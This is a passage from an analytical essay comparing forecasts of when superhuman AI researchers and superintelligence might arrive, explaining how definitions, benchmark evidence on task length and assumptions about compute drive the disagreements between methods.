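Davidson's toy model comes from outside the AI Futures Project, but it shouldn't count as separate evidence for 2027 because it only estimates how fast an explosion would be if one happened. It predicts superintelligence in about a year only if software progress can sustain an explosion without more chips. A week after Lifland and colleagues included the model, Davidson wrote that this question "could still go either way" and that he felt less bullish than they seemed to be.

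The methods that share the least with this group mostly give slower forecasts. They include the survey of AI authors, the large expert panel and Naam's analysis of real tasks at OpenAI and Google. Todd found that surveyed groups have a poor record on recent AI progress, so these slower forecasts cast less doubt on the faster ones than they would if the methods were otherwise equally good. The choice is between a cluster of well-informed but closely related forecasts and a more varied set from people who mostly know less about what is happening inside the companies. Averaging everything in the first table would hide this problem, because the result would depend mainly on how many versions of each method had been published.

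### Where the disagreements come from

Some of the largest gaps between the results come from differences in definitions. The expert panel's date of 2050 is for AI that is on sale, so a SAR inside one laboratory in 2027 would not contradict it. The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. Tadepalli uses it for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI), and Mowshowitz sometimes includes a SAR, while Kokotajlo and Lifland reserve it for AI much better than any human at everything. Depending on the multipliers, a SAR could arrive months or many years before superintelligence in this last sense.

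Other disagreements are about evidence, and better data could settle them: how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, whether other companies have seen similar acceleration, and whether benchmarks exaggerate progress on real research. The last question greatly affects forecast dates. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100, or almost seven doublings. If task length doubles every 131 days, as it has on METR's benchmark, AI would close that gap in about two and a half years. If it grows as slowly as OpenAI's figures imply for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, that would take about 13 years. Another year of such figures from several companies would show which growth rate is more accurate.

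No amount of current data can settle what happens after full automation, a point Tadepalli makes about the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect a slow takeoff often think that skill in other fields will require data from those fields, which an AI that is excellent at AI research can't simply invent. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, so its report contains almost no evidence about that step, but the step strongly affects the November forecasts. If someone gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028 implies that TED-AI would follow SAR within the year half the time, while a 65% chance implies that it would almost always do so.

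The other main disagreement about this period is over how much compute limits progress. Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly limit progress to several times its present pace, and the limits on parallel research that Epoch AI describes could slow it further.

These assumptions can matter more than what the methods agree on. Suppose SAR arrives in July 2027. With the multipliers of the 2025 forecast, artificial superintelligence follows in about April 2028. If the multiplier stays at 25 because chips are scarce, the same research takes until early 2032. If the delay is as long as surveyed AI authors expect between human-level and vastly superhuman machines, superintelligence arrives in about 2047.
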